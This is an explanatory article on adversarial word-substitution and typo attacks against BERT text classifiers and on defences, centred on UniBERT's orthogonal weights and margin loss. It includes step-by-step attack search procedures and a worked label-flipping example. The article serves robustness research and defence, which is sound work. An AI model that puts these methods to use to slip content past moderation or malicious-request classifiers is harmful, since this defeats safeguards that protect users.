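# Weight constraints and margin losses as defences for transformer text classifiers

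## How text classifiers are attacked and how their robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. It may label a film review positive or negative, or file a news item under world, sports, business or science. Since about 2019, the standard way to build one has been to take BERT, a transformer neural network that Google researchers pretrained on large amounts of text, and train it further on labelled examples of the task (fine-tuning). The resulting classifier is often right on more than 90% of ordinary texts. But swapping a few words for synonyms, or adding a couple of typos, can often make it misclassify a text that a human reader would still classify easily. Such an altered text is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is called an adversarial attack.

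The best-known defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples, which takes a lot of computation. Other defences take less because they don't use attacks in training. Some constrain the network's weight matrices so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, and others change the training loss to move the classes further apart. *Unitary Multi-Margin BERT for Robust Natural Language Processing* (Chang and Wang, 2024) combines both ideas in a model called UniBERT. Judging these methods requires knowing what the attacks do and what the published accuracy figures measure.

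BERT-style classifiers are still used for a good deal of bulk text screening. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation, gauging public opinion and sorting user feedback among their uses. *WADBERT* (2026) presents one that detects malicious web requests, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) mentions detecting harmful social media posts. In several of these uses, the people who write the texts have a motive to fool the classifier.

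### From sentence to label

BERT first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,522 entries. A lookup table supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the network adds a second vector for the token's position and a third for which of two input sentences it belongs to. Twelve layers with the same structure then transform the resulting list of vectors in turn.

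Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part multiplies every token's vector by three 768-by-768 matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's new vector. This allows "not" to change the vector of "good" three words later. A fourth matrix of the same size mixes the result. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the vector back to 768. Each part adds its output to its input and rescales the sum.

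After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes the vector of a marker token at the start of the text, passes it through one more square matrix and a nonlinearity, and multiplies it by a last matrix with one output per class. These outputs are the logits, the raw scores of the classes. The softmax function turns the logits y into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. How safe a correct prediction is depends on the logit gap, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. With two classes, a gap of 3.2 gives the correct class a probability of about 0.96, and a gap of zero gives it 0.5. A negative gap means the text is misclassified.

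### Three attacks and the search they share

An attacker who wants to flip the label by swapping words faces far too many combinations to try them all. As Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out, a text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words and ten substitutes apiece, that is about 7 × 10²⁰. TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, the three attacks that Chang and Wang used, all take the same shortcut, a greedy search guided by the classifier's own probabilities:

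1. Submit the original text and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Remove or blank out each word in turn, resubmit, and rank the words by how far the probability falls.
3. Take the highest-ranked word, try its permitted replacements, and keep the one that lowers the probability most.
4. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise move on to the next word, until none remains.

The attacks differ mainly in which replacements they permit. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. It skips function words such as "the" and collects up to 50 candidates for each remaining word from existing word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. A candidate must have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (1 means that two vectors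 point the same way). The altered sentence must also stay close to the original, as measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that represents a sentence as one vector. If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a thesaurus compiled by people. For each word, the attack finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct class, and ΔP is the size of that fall. It also measures the word's saliency, which is the fall in probability when an "unknown" token replaces the word. A softmax over all the saliencies gives each word a weight, and the product of weight and ΔP determines the order of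 replacement. PWWS can also replace the name of a person or place with another of the same type that is frequent in texts of other classes. It does not check whether the altered sentence remains similar to the original.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacks a classifier with five kinds of edit, most of them typos: insert a space into a word, delete an inner letter, swap two neighbouring inner letters, replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a vector space. For each word, the attack picks the edit that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct class. Misspelling works because most letter strings are not in a model's dictionary, and a word outside the dictionary has no learned vector. BERT has no vector for "fo0lish", so it splits the string into pieces that carry little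 of the original meaning. The original attack ranks sentences by importance before it ranks words. Later studies mostly use the version in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, which skips the sentence ranking, ranks words by the effect of deleting them, and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8.

For example, a sentiment classifier might have to label the review "The acting was superb and the story moved me" as positive or negative.

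| Text submitted | Probability of "positive" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.96 | Starting point |
| Without "superb" | 0.71 | Fall of 0.25, first in the ranking |
| Without "moved" | 0.85 | Fall of 0.11, second |
| Without "story" | 0.94 | Fall of 0.02, third |
| Without "acting" | 0.95 | Fall of 0.01, fourth |
| "superb" → "splendid" | 0.93 | Discard |
| "superb" → "terrific" | 0.78 | Keep |
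| "terrific" kept, "moved" → "touched" | 0.74 | Discard |
| "terrific" kept, "moved" → "shifted" | 0.31 | Label flips, but the sentence is less similar |
| "terrific" kept, "moved" → "stirred" | 0.46 | Label flips; stop here |

The attack took 15 queries, including the deletions of the five function words, which the table leaves out. The logit gap fell from 3.2 to 1.3 and then to −0.2. The word "terrific" did not change the label, and the attack kept it only because the classifier's confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.78. If the classifier had returned exactly 1 for every text until the label changed, the search would have had nothing to guide it, although the final adversarial text would still exist.

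### What the accuracy figures count

Clean accuracy, or pre-attack accuracy, is the share of unmodified test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Post-attack accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack on each of them. Chang and Wang computed both on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per task. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier mislabels after the attack. Post-attack accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate.

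In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. They measured a clean accuracy of 94.57% and a TextFooler success rate of 84.99%. The same conversion gives a post-attack accuracy of 14.2%, close to the 12.5% found by Jin and colleagues and the 13.4% found by Chang and Wang, so the basic vulnerability replicates well across laboratories.

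The query budget is the number of times an attacker may query the classifier about one text. Longer texts need more queries. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 357 on AG News items of 43 words and 4,403 on fake-news articles of 885 words. An unlimited budget does not make a greedy search exhaustive, because the search ends once it has gone through its ranked list of words. Chang and Wang therefore went too far in describing the accuracies they measured without a limit as the lowest possible. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with unlimited queries and the same permitted replacements for each. Greedy search with words ranked by deletion flipped the prediction for 33.7% of the texts, using 189 queries on average. Beam search, which keeps the eight best altered texts at each step instead of one, flipped 42.7% with 5,546 queries, and a method based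 on a population of altered texts flipped 47.2% with about 20,000. Some texts that survive an attack therefore have adversarial versions that the search missed, so post-attack accuracy is an upper limit on robustness.

Robustness results also depend on which model the adversarial texts were made to fool. A static attack generates one set of altered texts, usually against an ordinary model, and tests every classifier on that set. A model-specific attack runs a fresh search against each classifier, which is harder to withstand because the search finds that classifier's own weak spots. Chang and Wang used model-specific attacks throughout but called them "targeted". *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) follows the usual convention, in which a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. In that sense, all the attacks on UniBERT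 were untargeted. A model-specific attack is also different from an adaptive one, in which the attacker knows what defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it.

Attackers also differ in what they can observe. In a score-based attack, such as the three searches above, they receive the class probabilities. In a hard-label attack, they receive only the predicted class. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes two hard-label attacks, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, which replace many words at once until the label flips, then move the text back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate directly how the output responds to each word. TextBugger also has a gradient-based version.

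Attacks with more access to the model are not always stronger. Of five attacks tested on WADBERT's web requests, the gradient-based A2T-MLM had the highest success rate and TextFooler the lowest. But A2T, a related gradient-based attack, ranked last of three in a recent test on film reviews.

### Undefended classifiers in 2026

That test comes from Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. They ran three word-substitution attacks against standard classifiers with no defence. BAE uses a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks, to find words that fit the context. A2T ranks words by gradients. GAversary, their own method, is a genetic algorithm that maintains a population of altered texts, recombines the more successful ones and adds further random swaps. It measures success by the classifier's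 scores.

| BERT classifier | Clean accuracy | After BAE | After A2T | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (20 words on average) | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| AG News (43 words on average) | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

GAversary's success came with more conspicuous edits. On film reviews, it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE, and used about twice as many queries.

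Newer encoders are still vulnerable. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, as a detector of machine-written text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the detector caught only 53% of machine-written texts that had been altered with a mixture of word-level changes.

The classifier in the AG News row of the table is nearly the same as the one for which Chang and Wang measured 13.4% with TextFooler, and their clean accuracies differ by half a point. One appears fairly robust and the other almost defenceless because the attacks were different. Yoo and colleagues isolated part of this effect by keeping the deletion-ranking search fixed and changing the source of replacements along with its similarity checks. On Yelp reviews, the success rate against BERT was 33.7% with synonym vectors, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, another hand-built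 database of word meanings. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, argue on similar evidence that the set of permitted replacements matters much more than the search method. A post-attack accuracy therefore means very little without its attack settings, and a comparison between two defences is fair only if the settings match.

### Does the altered text still mean the same?

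An attack shows that a classifier is wrong only if the altered text still deserves its original label, which software cannot reliably check. Li and colleagues noticed that some word vectors place "worst" and "better" close together because they appear in similar sentences, although swapping them would reverse a review's meaning. Singh and colleagues found that the BAE attack replaced "powerful" with "short" in a sentence of praise.

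Hauser and colleagues paid people to judge whether word swaps preserved meaning. For each of four attacks, they showed 100 swaps with a few words of context and the changed word highlighted, and asked for a rating on a seven-point scale. TextFooler did best, but its average of 3.47 was still below the neutral midpoint. Only 24% of its swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS. Most attacks need several swaps, and one bad swap makes the whole text unacceptable. If each swap is acceptable with probability 0.24, a text with three swaps is acceptable with probability 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Averaging over the actual numbers of swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve meaning. They treated swaps as independent, which is inaccurate, but they think this favours the attacks.

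By contrast, Jin and colleagues, who introduced TextFooler, had found that judges considered its sentences similar to the originals, and in the study that introduced TextBugger, human readers still recognised 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. Part of the disagreement comes from presentation, because judges who compare two long documents may miss a changed word that they would notice if it were highlighted. The studies also apply different standards, with some testing whether the text keeps its meaning and others whether it keeps its correct label. When A2T changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item about space tourism, the meaning changes but the topic does not, so a classifier that now files the item under sports has made a real mistake. The label is the better standard for measuring a classifier's robustness. By that standard, the estimate of 96% to 99% overstates how many adversarial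 examples are worthless, but it still shows that many are poor.

Raising the similarity threshold has limited benefit. In Hauser and colleagues' test, BAE required a sentence similarity of 0.936, yet its swaps received the lowest scores of all. A threshold of 0.98, which earlier researchers had proposed, would reject many swaps that the judges accepted. The problem persists in more recent attacks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts targeted an adversarially trained classifier, which probably forced heavier edits.

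### Adversarial training and why it is expensive

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels of the altered texts. Morris and colleagues' version trains on clean texts for a few passes, then replaces every training text with an adversarial version, and repeats the attack periodically as the model's weaknesses change. Attacking images takes fairly little computation because the attacker can use a gradient to adjust all the pixels at once. As Ren and colleagues note, an adjusted word vector usually corresponds to no word, so an attacker on text has to search for changes that work. TextFooler averages 357 queries per text, so attacking the 120,000 training texts of AG News once would take about 43 million runs of the classifier. Developers can avoid the search by perturbing the word vectors directly, but the model then trains on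 inputs that usually correspond to no real text.

Adversarial training can also greatly reduce clean accuracy. Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 3,000 film-review sentences. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.2% to 29.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.3% to 61.9%. The drop is probably larger than usual because the training set was so small. Adversarial training protects only partly against attacks it didn't include. Ahmed and colleagues trained Bangla classifiers on all the attack families together, which lowered the success of every attack they tested.

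Hauser and colleagues tried a simpler defence, replacing important words with randomly drawn neighbours during training, without running any attack. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.1%. On AG News the success rate fell less, from 85.0% to 52.4%. A defence that needs more computation is worth using only if it beats this baseline.

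### How far a network can stretch a small change

Constraining the weights starts from geometry. The length of a vector (a, b) is √(a² + b²), so (3, 4) has length 5, and the distance between two vectors is the length of their difference. Consider a matrix A that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Two inputs that differ by (0.1, 0) come out 0.2 apart, while two that differ by (0, 0.1) come out 0.05 apart. No pair of inputs ends up more than twice as far apart as it began, and some pairs reach that factor. The number 2 is the Lipschitz constant of A. For any function f, it is the smallest number L for which

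‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for length.

The Lipschitz constant matters in deep networks because differences can grow at each layer. Applying A twelve times in a row, once for each layer of BERT, increases a difference of 0.1 in the first coordinate to about 410. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the functions' constants, but it is often much lower. For example, applying A, swapping the two coordinates, and applying A again turns (a, b) into (2a, b/2), then (b/2, 2a), then (b, a). The product of the constants is 4, but the whole chain only swaps the coordinates, so its constant is 1.

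A rotation by 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a), preserves all lengths and distances, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Square real matrices that preserve lengths and distances are called orthogonal. Applying any number of them in sequence leaves the size of a change to the input the same.

In a text classifier, x and x′ are the word vectors of the original and the altered text. Swapping one word for another moves the input by the distance between their vectors, and the Lipschitz constant limits how far the logits can move in response. If that limit is too small to close the logit gap, no permitted swap can flip the label, whatever search the attacker uses. Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of the logit gap to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies both by ten, and every existing adversarial example still works.

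## UniBERT: orthogonal attention weights with a multi-margin loss

UniBERT tries to improve both parts of that ratio. A different training loss widens the logit gap, and orthogonal weight matrices in attention pass on a small change without enlarging it. The model comes from Chang's 2022 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, *Unitary Neural Networks*, which also uses orthogonal weights in an image classifier that needs no normalisation layers and in a small simulated quantum network. Chang and Wang posted the chapter on text as a separate paper in October 2024, with almost the same experiments. *UniBERT* (2025) describes an unrelated multilingual model with the same name.

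### A loss that demands a margin

Developers normally fine-tune BERT with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. UniBERT drops both softmax and cross-entropy during fine-tuning and works on the logits directly. For one text with logits yⱼ and correct class c, the multi-margin loss is

L = Σ max(0, yⱼ + ε − y_c), summed over all classes j other than c

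and training minimises its average over a batch of texts. The margin parameter ε sets how far the correct logit must exceed each of the others. Once the logit gap reaches ε, the loss is zero. UniBERT uses ε = 100.

Suppose a news item about a football match gets the logits 60 for sports, 10 for world, −20 for business and −45 for science. The world class contributes 10 + 100 − 60 = 50 to the loss, and business contributes −20 + 100 − 60 = 20. Science contributes nothing because it already trails sports by more than the margin of 100, so the loss is 70. The next training step raises the sports logit, lowers the world and business logits, and leaves science alone. Under cross-entropy, the same four logits give a loss of about 2 × 10⁻²², and this text would have almost stopped affecting training long before. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain, whereas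 the multi-margin loss keeps a constant gradient for each wrong class until that class trails by the full margin, when the gradient drops to zero.

Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, apply the same idea by looking for the boundary with the widest margin between two sets of fixed points. In a neural network, training also moves the points, because it adjusts the layers that produce them. Chang expects a large ε to make the network represent the classes more distinctly. But the network can satisfy the loss more easily by multiplying its last matrix by a large number, which widens every logit gap and enlarges every perturbation by the same factor. A large margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if something else limits this scaling.

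### What the orthogonal matrices cover

The mathematical guarantee behind UniBERT concerns a single matrix. If U is orthogonal, then UᵀU is the identity matrix I, and for any original vector x and altered vector x′

‖Ux − Ux′‖² = (x − x′)ᵀUᵀU(x − x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ(x − x′) = ‖x − x′‖².

An unconstrained matrix might shrink some perturbations, and UniBERT gives up that possibility in exchange for never enlarging one.

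Chang and Wang imposed the constraint on the query, key, value and output matrices of all twelve attention parts. They left the others free, with the following result for a four-class task:

| Matrices | Number | Parameters | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (30,522 × 768) | 1 | 23,440,896 | No |
| Position and sentence vectors | 2 | 394,752 | No |
| Attention (768 × 768) | 48 | 28,311,552 | Yes |
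| Feed-forward (768 × 3,072 and back) | 24 | 56,623,104 | No |
| Classifier (768 × 768) | 1 | 589,824 | No |
| Final projection (768 × 4) | 1 | 3,072 | No |
| Total | 77 | 109,363,200 | |

Chang and Wang report that 62.3% of the matrices are orthogonal, which is 48 of 77. Those 48 hold about 26% of the parameters (28.3 million of 109.4 million). The feed-forward matrices hold twice as many parameters as the attention matrices.

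UniBERT leaves its feed-forward matrices unconstrained because only a square matrix can be strictly orthogonal. But a rectangular matrix that maps a vector to a higher dimension can also preserve its length, and one that maps to a lower dimension can be built never to increase it. Chang's own image classifier applied the idea to rectangular matrices. UniBERT also leaves the classifier matrix unconstrained, although it is square, to retain some clean accuracy. This matters more than the matrix's small size suggests, because a network can most easily inflate its logits through its last two matrices.

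The theorem therefore covers 48 separate multiplications but not the operations between them. The feed-forward matrices can stretch a perturbation, and adding each part's output to its input can double a difference even when the part itself preserves distances. UniBERT has no proven limit on how far a word swap can move the logits, and a limit for a whole transformer also requires changes to the attention mechanism.

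### Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training

An ordinary training step changes every entry of a matrix a little, after which the matrix is no longer orthogonal. UniBERT repairs it after each step:

1. Update the matrix W in the usual way.
2. Factor it as W = QR, where Q is orthogonal and R has only zeros below its diagonal.
3. Put the signs of R's diagonal entries, +1 or −1, on the diagonal of a matrix S that is zero elsewhere.
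4. Overwrite W with U = QS.

The result is orthogonal because UᵀU = SᵀQᵀQS = SᵀS = I. A QR factorisation determines each column of Q only up to sign, so without the third step the software might return a column pointing the opposite way, which would make the weights change abruptly.

Chang and Wang call U the closest unitary projection of W, which is wrong in general. Take

W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],

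whose columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix already has zeros below its diagonal, so its QR factorisation is the identity times W, and the procedure returns the identity. The distance between two matrices is the square root of the summed squares of their entries' differences, and here it is 1. The nearest orthogonal matrix is the polar factor of W, approximately [[0.894, 0.447], [−0.447, 0.894]], at a distance of only 0.73. QR works through the columns in order. It keeps the direction of the first and makes each later column give way to the ones before it. The polar factor spreads the correction over all of them.

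The difference remains even when the steps are small. For example, if the loss is twice the top-right entry of a 2 × 2 matrix plus the bottom-left entry, it is 0 at the identity, and a gradient step of size 0.01 from there gives [[1, −0.02], [−0.01, 1]]. Replacing that matrix with its polar factor lowers the loss to about −0.005, but the QR procedure raises it to +0.01, which is worse than before the step. UniBERT did learn its tasks, so the problem can't have been severe in practice, but it may still have reduced accuracy, and the polar factor would have been the safer choice. Chang's image classifier avoided the problem by computing each orthogonal matrix as the exponential of an antisymmetric one, because that exponential is orthogonal whatever values training gives the antisymmetric matrix.

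### Training and attacks

An ordinary pretrained BERT does not have orthogonal attention matrices, so Chang pretrained UniBERT from scratch on BookCorpus, which contains 74 million sentences from eleven thousand books. The model was trained to predict words hidden at random with a probability of 15%. Pretraining took 700,000 steps with 16 sequences of 512 tokens, and every step ended with the QR repair. Chang then fine-tuned the model for five passes over each of three labelled datasets, again with the repair.

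The datasets are AG News, positive and negative Yelp reviews, and the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each SNLI item is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Chang and Wang ran the PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler attacks on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, with no limit on queries.

They searched for new adversarial texts against every model, and a test in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows why that was right. Si and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of film-review sentences with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. They then fine-tuned BERT again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The new model scored 45.4% on the old adversarial texts, which made it look strongly defended, but a new search against it reduced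 its accuracy to 3.5%.

The main results compare UniBERT with an ordinary BERT that Chang and Wang downloaded in pretrained form and fine-tuned on the same tasks.

| Accuracy | AG News: BERT | AG News: UniBERT | SNLI: BERT | SNLI: UniBERT | Yelp: BERT | Yelp: UniBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6% | 92.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| After PWWS | 32.4% | 85.4% | 1.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% | 75.3% |
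| After TextBugger | 35.8% | 83.1% | 4.0% | 18.7% | 15.9% | 79.6% |
| After TextFooler | 13.4% | 82.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

The gains on AG News and Yelp are far too large to be due to chance, which moves these figures by only a point or two with 1,000 texts. Clean accuracy falls by 2.3 points on AG News and 2.1 on Yelp. On SNLI, UniBERT loses 3.5 points of clean accuracy, and TextFooler still makes it misclassify about four in five of the pairs it had classified correctly. This may be partly due to the task. Whether one short sentence follows from another often depends on a single word, so a word swap that the attack permits can change the correct answer, in which case a classifier should not keep the old label.

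Chang and Wang noticed that UniBERT's accuracy varies by only 3 to 4 points between attacks, compared with 22 points for BERT on AG News, and they take this as a sign that the defence does not depend on the attack. But all three attacks use the same search guided by probabilities, so the small variation is weak evidence about attacks that search in another way.

UniBERT's gains seem unlikely to come from having fewer free parameters or from different pretraining. An orthogonal matrix of size n has only n(n − 1)/2 free parameters instead of n², so UniBERT's attention parts have about half as many as usual. But two smaller relatives of BERT did worse than BERT itself under TextFooler on AG News, with ALBERT scoring 8.7% and DistilBERT 10.6%. UniBERT was also pretrained on far less text than the downloaded BERT, which learned from Wikipedia as well as books. Less pretraining should reduce robustness,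 if anything, because RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, reached 16.7%. The difference in pretraining could explain some of UniBERT's lost clean accuracy. An ordinary BERT pretrained on the same books for the same number of steps would have isolated the effect of pretraining.

### What each half contributes

Chang and Wang tested the two changes separately in an ablation, a test that removes a method's components one at a time. They ran it only on Yelp.

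| Model | Clean accuracy | After PWWS | After TextBugger | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.4% | 3.9% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Orthogonal weights only | 95.9% | 3.1% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Multi-margin loss only | 82.9% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 54.8% |
| Both (UniBERT) | 93.3% | 75.3% | 79.6% | 75.9% |

Orthogonal weights alone do not improve robustness. The small declines in the second row could be due to chance. Chang and Wang argue that an attacker with unlimited queries will eventually find a large perturbation, and that a matrix that preserves distances passes it on at full size. If the logit gap is small, this perturbation is enough to flip the label. They infer that the network needs a wide margin before it can benefit from orthogonality.

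The multi-margin loss alone supplies 71% to 83% of the total gain, depending on the attack, but it lowers clean accuracy by 12.5 points. Adding the orthogonal weights recovers most of that accuracy. Texts that the model misclassifies before an attack also count as failures after it, so part of the apparent improvement in robustness is this recovery. The share of correctly classified texts that survive the attack excludes this effect. Adding the orthogonal weights raises that share from 76% to 81% under PWWS, from 76% to 85% under TextBugger, and from 66% to 81% under TextFooler. By this measure, orthogonality improves robustness by 5 to 15 points, rather than the 12 to 21 points in the table.

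Even this smaller contribution is uncertain, because Chang chose ε = 100 for UniBERT and used the same value for the model without orthogonal weights. A network without that constraint may train poorly with such an extreme margin and do better with ε = 10 or 20. That network's clean accuracy of 82.9%, on a task where BERT reaches 95.4%, suggests that something went wrong in fine-tuning. A fair ablation would have tuned ε for each model separately. The table doesn't show whether orthogonality limits perturbations, as the theorem suggests, or mainly helps the network train with a very large margin.

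### Choosing the margin

Chang chose ε by fine-tuning UniBERT on Yelp with values from 0.01 to 1,000. Post-attack accuracy rose quickly as ε grew and was highest at 100, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Weak robustness at low values is to be expected, because with ε = 0.01 the loss on a text reaches zero once the correct logit leads every other logit by 0.01. Chang suggests a smaller value for users who can't accept a drop in clean accuracy.

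The sweep scored each value of ε with PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler, the same attacks used for the main results. Reporting the best of several settings on the task used to choose it inflates the score, although with 1,000 texts the effect should be a point or two, not seventy. AG News and SNLI reused the value chosen on Yelp, so their results are free of this bias. The sweep also weakens the description of UniBERT as independent of the attack, since a developer who follows Chang's recipe needs attacks to find ε. More importantly, the sweep favours values that make these particular attacks fail to find adversarial texts, even if such texts still exist.

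To check that the loss had separated the classes, Chang and Wang measured how far the logits for 950 Yelp reviews that the models classified correctly lay from the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal.

| Model | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| UniBERT | 72.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 16.4 |

The dissertation gives the standard deviations, and the paper gives the variances. The last column, the mean divided by the variance, does not correct for scaling of the logits, although Chang and Wang introduced it for that purpose and take its threefold rise as confirmation that the classes are further apart. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies the mean by ten and the variance by a hundred, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its value even though the classifier makes the same predictions. Dividing the mean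 by the standard deviation would have cancelled the scale. That ratio rises from 5.5 to 34, so UniBERT's logits are not just BERT's logits multiplied by twelve.

These distances, however, are almost exactly what the loss requires. In the plane of two logits, the distance to the boundary is the logit gap divided by √2, so the required gap of 100 corresponds to a distance of 70.7. The measured mean of 72.4 corresponds to a gap of 102. Training pushed each review to the required margin and little further, which also explains the small spread. None of this shows that the texts are harder to attack. That depends on how far a typical word swap moves UniBERT's logits. If it moves them twelve times as far as in BERT, the wider gap gives no added protection. A gap of 102 also makes the computed probability of the predicted class exactly 1, so the attacks may have failed either because no successful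 word swaps existed or because changes in that probability could no longer guide the search for them.

### Perturbations on their way through the layers

Chang and Wang's closest measurement of the movement comes from the layers before the classifier. They altered 1,000 AG News texts with TextFooler and used cosine similarity to compare the network's internal vectors for the original and altered texts after each of the twelve layers. In BERT, the similarity fluctuates from layer to layer and is lowest after layer 11, where it averages 0.77 (standard deviation 0.14). In UniBERT, it rises towards the later layers and averages 0.96 after layer 11 (standard deviation 0.07). These means correspond to angles of roughly 40 and 16 degrees.

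Chang and Wang conclude that the orthogonal attention matrices stabilise the perturbation even though most of the network is unconstrained. The figures are consistent with that, but the lower similarity in BERT may be a result of the successful attacks and not their cause. TextFooler succeeded on most texts against BERT and on few against UniBERT, and a text whose label has flipped must have a different representation near the end of the network. Comparing only texts on which both attacks failed, or applying the same random synonym swaps to both models, would have removed this confound.

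A high cosine similarity is also hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the model. If two unrelated news items have a similarity of 0.9 in UniBERT, then 0.96 is unremarkable. Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of the vectors, and the vectors are compared before two unconstrained matrices turn the last one into logits. UniBERT differs from BERT in its loss as well as its weights, so the experiment would have been more informative with all four models from the ablation.

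### Comparison with other defences

Chang and Wang compared UniBERT with three earlier defences and found that it beat them all on every attack. Two of the three rely on adversarial training. Si and colleagues' AMDA adds texts altered by PWWS or TextFooler to the training data, then mixes pairs of training texts to create more examples. It averages their internal vectors with random weights and their labels in the same proportion, so the classifier should give a mixture of 70% sports and 30% business those probabilities. The SMix variant mixes only the vector of the marker token at the start, while TMix mixes the vectors of all tokens. The second defence, MRAT, adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the artificial examples close to the original data, and MRAT+ also alters clean texts.

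*InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses no altered texts. It adds two terms to the loss, both based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first reduces the information that each word's vector carries about the word, on the theory that an attacker exploits superfluous detail. The second ties the representation of the whole sentence more closely to words that matter to the prediction without being easy to attack. To find these words, the method ranks words by how strongly the loss responds to a change in their vectors and selects a middle band, for example between the 50th and 80th percentiles. Wang and colleagues designed and tested the method for language inference and question answering, not for sorting news or reviews.

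Chang and Wang ran InfoBERT themselves but copied the figures for AMDA and MRAT from the original publications. The AMDA results on AG News are for RoBERTa, not BERT, and come from a different sample (a tenth of the test set) and a somewhat weaker attack. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested many defences under the same rules, and their results for TextFooler on AG News show how much the figures depend on who measures them.

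| Model | Test of AMDA | Independent benchmark | Test of UniBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | 19.1% | 13.4% |
| RoBERTa | 25.5% | – | 16.7% |
| AMDA | 56.3% (RoBERTa) | 37.5% (BERT) | Copied from the first column |
| InfoBERT | – | 31.8% | 12.9% |
| UniBERT | – | – | 82.3% |

The benchmark allowed TextFooler to change at most 30% of the words and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. It also capped queries at 50 per word of the text, but a greedy search with 50 candidates per word rarely needs more. InfoBERT gained almost 13 points over BERT under these rules, while Chang and Wang found no gain. Either the method helps only when the attacker can change a limited number of words, or Chang and Wang's version was poorly tuned. AMDA did much worse than in its own paper and slightly worse than plain adversarial training, which reached 38.6%.

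None of these discrepancies is nearly large enough to close the gap on AG News. Even with the entire 9-point difference between the two RoBERTa results added to its score, AMDA is still 26 points behind before the correction, which lowers its score further because it faced the easier attack. UniBERT does lead on AG News under these attacks, but AMDA's clean accuracy is about two points higher, at about 94%.

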